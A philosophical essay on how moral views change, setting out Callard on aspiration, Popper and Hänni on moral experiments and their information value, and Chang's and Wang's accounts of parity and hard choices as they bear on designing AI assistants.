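Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), looks at changes in what a person values that take years. A student enrols in a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't yet be acting on the music's full value, since she doesn't hear it, but if she only wanted a good grade she wouldn't be aspiring to anything. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she only partly grasps. The student expects to understand that reason better as she learns.

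The three therefore disagree about what is discovered and what is created. Callard holds that the student learns to appreciate a value that was already there, and creates a self capable of appreciating it. Paul holds that the mother discovers what having a child is like, and that the experience changes her preferences without her willing each change. Chang holds that the woman creates a new reason by committing.

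Callard's account is the closest to ordinary learning, because the student can be wrong about the music and a good teacher can correct her. But a cult recruit may also trust his teachers, practise for years and believe he is coming to see something he used to miss. He and the music student could describe their progress in the same words.

### An experiment with no surprises

*Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) describes a much smaller change. A friend asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You would usually lie, but this time you tell the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes into something else, exactly as you predicted. Yet you now think you should tell the truth more often in such cases.

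Popper and Hänni call an act a moral experiment when someone uses it to test a moral claim, for example that telling the truth here would be a small wrong. The results are her moral intuitions, which Popper and Hänni regard as messy and possibly biased data. They consider the objection that anyone who could foresee all her possible reactions could change her mind without acting. They reply that people often leave things out when they imagine a case. Acting may make someone notice that mercy matters when she had been thinking only about justice.

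They also calculate what such information is worth. If T<sub>i</sub> are the moral theories she thinks might be true, the value of an action a is

$$V(a) = \sum_i P(T_i)\, V_i(a \mid T_i),$$

where V<sub>i</sub> is the value that theory i gives to the action if that theory is correct. In their example, someone is unsure whether animals matter morally. If they do, a day as a vegan is worth 100 and a day as an omnivore is worth 0. If they don't, the figures are 100 and 200. She thinks the two theories equally likely and tosses a coin each day to decide what to eat. On day T of a life of 10,000 days, she can take a class in butchering a chicken, which will show her which theory is true.

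The coin picks the wrong diet half the time, and each wrong choice is 100 worse than the right one. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 50 a day, and she should take the class if it costs less than 50(10,000 − T). The draft's figure of 100 a day does not account for the days when the coin is right. A moral experiment is worth more early in life, because there is more time to use the result.

The calculation assumes that one theory was true before the class and that the class reveals which one. But butchering a chicken might simply harden her. She would leave as confident that animals don't matter as if she had learned it, and the formula would count her new indifference as knowledge.

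### One record, three explanations

The episode with the dress has the same problem. Even if a learner has a complete record of what you believed, what you did, how your friend reacted and what you believed afterwards, at least three explanations fit that record.

| Explanation | Was lying right before? | Is honesty right now? |
|---|---|---|
| You discovered a truth | No | Yes |
| The act changed your standard | Yes | Yes |
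| Only your opinion moved, and for the worse | Yes | No |

Let r be the record, D the claim that you discovered a truth and C the claim that the act changed your standard. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r \mid C)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(C)}.$$

If the record is equally likely under both claims, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the learner's odds do not change, no matter how many more records of the same kind it receives. Popper and Hänni recognise that people with different metaethical views can describe the same update differently. A realist may say that she perceived a moral fact, while an anti-realist may say that he is working out what he cares about.

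Wang finds a similar ambiguity in a single choice. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along. Or she may have found the choice hard, then either picked arbitrarily or reasoned her way to a preference. The booking is the same in each case, so a system trained on bookings can't distinguish the three cases.

To tell discovery from a changed standard, the learner needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Researchers could recruit 200 people who are unsure about white lies and randomly assign half to be frank for a month while the others tell polite lies. The groups would then swap. Suppose that 70 per cent of the frank group favour honesty after the first month, compared with 40 per cent of the others, but that 60 per cent of both groups favour it after the swap. The order would have had no lasting effect, as one would expect if people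 were learning about something that didn't depend on the path they took. If such agreement has a probability of 0.8 under discovery and 0.2 if acts change standards, it multiplies the odds in favour of discovery by four. A lasting gap would be evidence for changed standards.

Agreement can still be misleading. Popper and Hänni warn that ten experiments with the same flaw provide less evidence than ten with independent flaws. Similarly, the participants may share a culture or get their advice from the same chatbot. Frankness might also change everyone's standards in the same direction, much as a drug affects most people in the same way. Agreement between people from different societies, with different advisers and histories, would be better evidence. Even then, an opponent of realism could attribute it to human nature.

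Lasting disagreement is ambiguous too, because some people may not have had enough experience. But if Chang is right, people should largely agree about which options are bad and choose differently among the rest, without thinking that those who chose otherwise are mistaken. An interviewer could also ask participants whether they were wrong before. They will probably say yes if they think they discovered a truth, and no if they think they made a commitment. Their answers would show how they understand the change, though they may misunderstand it.

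The interviewer could also ask what a participant had previously overlooked, then point it out to people who had never tried the experiment. If those people came to agree, the participant would seem to have found something that others could see too. But in Landes and colleagues' experiments, advice with good reasons moved people no more than advice without reasons, so the researchers would need a comparison group that heard the conclusion without the reason.

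### Ethical theories as learning algorithms

A person who keeps revising her moral views is running something like an online learning algorithm, which takes in cases as they arrive instead of all at once. An ethical theory can serve as that algorithm. It compresses many past judgments into a few principles and determines how new judgments change those principles. Two theories that currently recommend the same actions may therefore respond very differently to the next surprising case.

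A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences, so a small change in her estimates of those consequences can reverse what she should do. This sensitivity helps when her estimates are good, but is dangerous when they are noisy or someone is trying to deceive her. Fixed rules are more stable, but pressure can build up until they break. A person who asks which virtues her actions are strengthening may change more smoothly, but she can still get stuck with whatever her culture happens to admire. It would therefore be reasonable to choose a theory partly for the evidence one expects to encounter, or to keep several theories and think harder when they disagree.

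This comparison leaves open where the process is heading. It may be converging on a moral truth, so that later views are generally more accurate. Or it may be open-ended, with each generation building on the problems and answers of the last. For example, religious freedom in Europe developed in response to religious wars, and a different history might have led to different values. The two possibilities can be partly reconciled if we would discover that continued development is itself worth wanting.

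*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI system should stay as uncertain about morality as its constraints allow. New arguments and moral experiences add constraints, which narrow the range of views. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. With two theories and no evidence, it is highest when each theory has a probability of one half. The proposal also includes a controller to keep the system within limits set by a constitution, so that it can resist moral drift and manipulation.

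Uncertainty does not represent parity, though staying uncertain is sensible under either picture because it keeps the system from fixing an answer too early. A system that gives "law is better" and "philosophy is better" a probability of one half each leaves no probability for both being false. If the careers are on a par, both claims are false, and the system could give that a probability of one. Wang similarly argues that entropy alone can't identify choices that are hard in Chang's sense, because an even split in a model's predictions may also come from ignorance or from two equally good options.

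### Machines and hard choices

Chang thinks that designers have built AI systems on a mistaken view of value. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), she argued that if we can't teach machines human values, we must accept that the machines will be of limited use to us. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two mistakes. One is to replace a value with something easier to measure, as when a hiring program looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. The other is to assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. She kept to this diagnosis in an interview for a student newspaper, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), and said that the present course would certainly lead to misaligned AI.

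Wang agrees that current systems can't recognise hard choices. Most combine their objectives into a single score, which guarantees that one option scores higher or the two tie. Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Such a list may contain both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, even though the choice between them is easy.

Wang suggests using several scoring rules with slightly different weights. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 5 for excitement, and philosophy scores 5 and 8. A rule that gives security a weight of 0.6 and excitement 0.4 favours law by 6.8 to 6.2, and a rule with the weights reversed favours philosophy by the same margin. Because the rules disagree, the system flags the choice as hard. If the law firm offers more security and that score rises to 8.5, the rules still disagree, just as adding whipped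 cream didn't settle the choice of dessert. If it rises to 10, both rules favour law. He offers this as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested it. Someone would also have to decide which weights are permissible, and that decision would affect how many choices the system flags.

Chang leads a project that would ask people to resolve the choices a system flags. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, a hiring committee would say what matters most to it when two candidates are on a par, and its answer would also change how the algorithm handles later cases. The team is also developing an app that would take users through the values at stake in a personal decision and draw out possible commitments. The project was to last one year and use simplified models, so it can show at most that such a design is feasible.

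The app could influence the commitments it asks for by, for example, describing security more warmly than excitement. Wang also has the practical worry that a driverless car can't stop to ask its passenger about every hard choice. And people have long accepted older computer programs that couldn't recognise hard choices.

A designer might let the machine choose between options by tossing a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says this is permissible when the machine is uncertain or the options can't be compared, but never when they are on a par. Ruling it out for all options on a par seems too strict. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not in a case like that of Sartre's student. Chang herself allows people to drift into a career because it is the easiest path, and it is hard to see why tossing a coin would be worse.

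### Forecasting a commitment

The designer could also have the machine predict what the person would choose. Suppose an assistant has records of thousands of people like the woman choosing between law and philosophy, and it correctly gives a 95 per cent chance that she will commit to philosophy. This is compatible with Chang's argument, and in Cheng's account of her talk, Chang accepts that machines can predict our commitments. But she claims that if the person never actually commits, the machine's values and the person's will diverge.

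A defender of Chang can explain this with a promise. Even if you are certain your neighbour would promise to help you on Friday if you asked, he doesn't owe you that help until he promises. Likewise, if the assistant enrols the woman in a philosophy course because of its forecast, she doesn't yet have the reason that her commitment would create. Telling her the forecast is also risky, since she may go along with it because the assistant is usually right. The forecast of her career would then be correct, but by Chang's standard she would have drifted.

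The harm this does is less clear at first, because philosophy and law were on a par and so the assistant hasn't put her in a worse career. The difference shows in later decisions. A woman who has committed to intellectual excitement has a reason to turn down a dull, well-paid job. Someone who drifted into the same career may lack that reason, so an assistant that declined the job on her behalf would be relying on a commitment she never made.

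Realists would say that the forecast and the commitment are both facts about the woman's psychology, and that neither can change what is basically valuable. Even if that is true, the assistant still has to know whether it has a forecast or a commitment. It also has to keep checking, because Chang thinks a person can withdraw a commitment as soon as she can no longer stand behind it.
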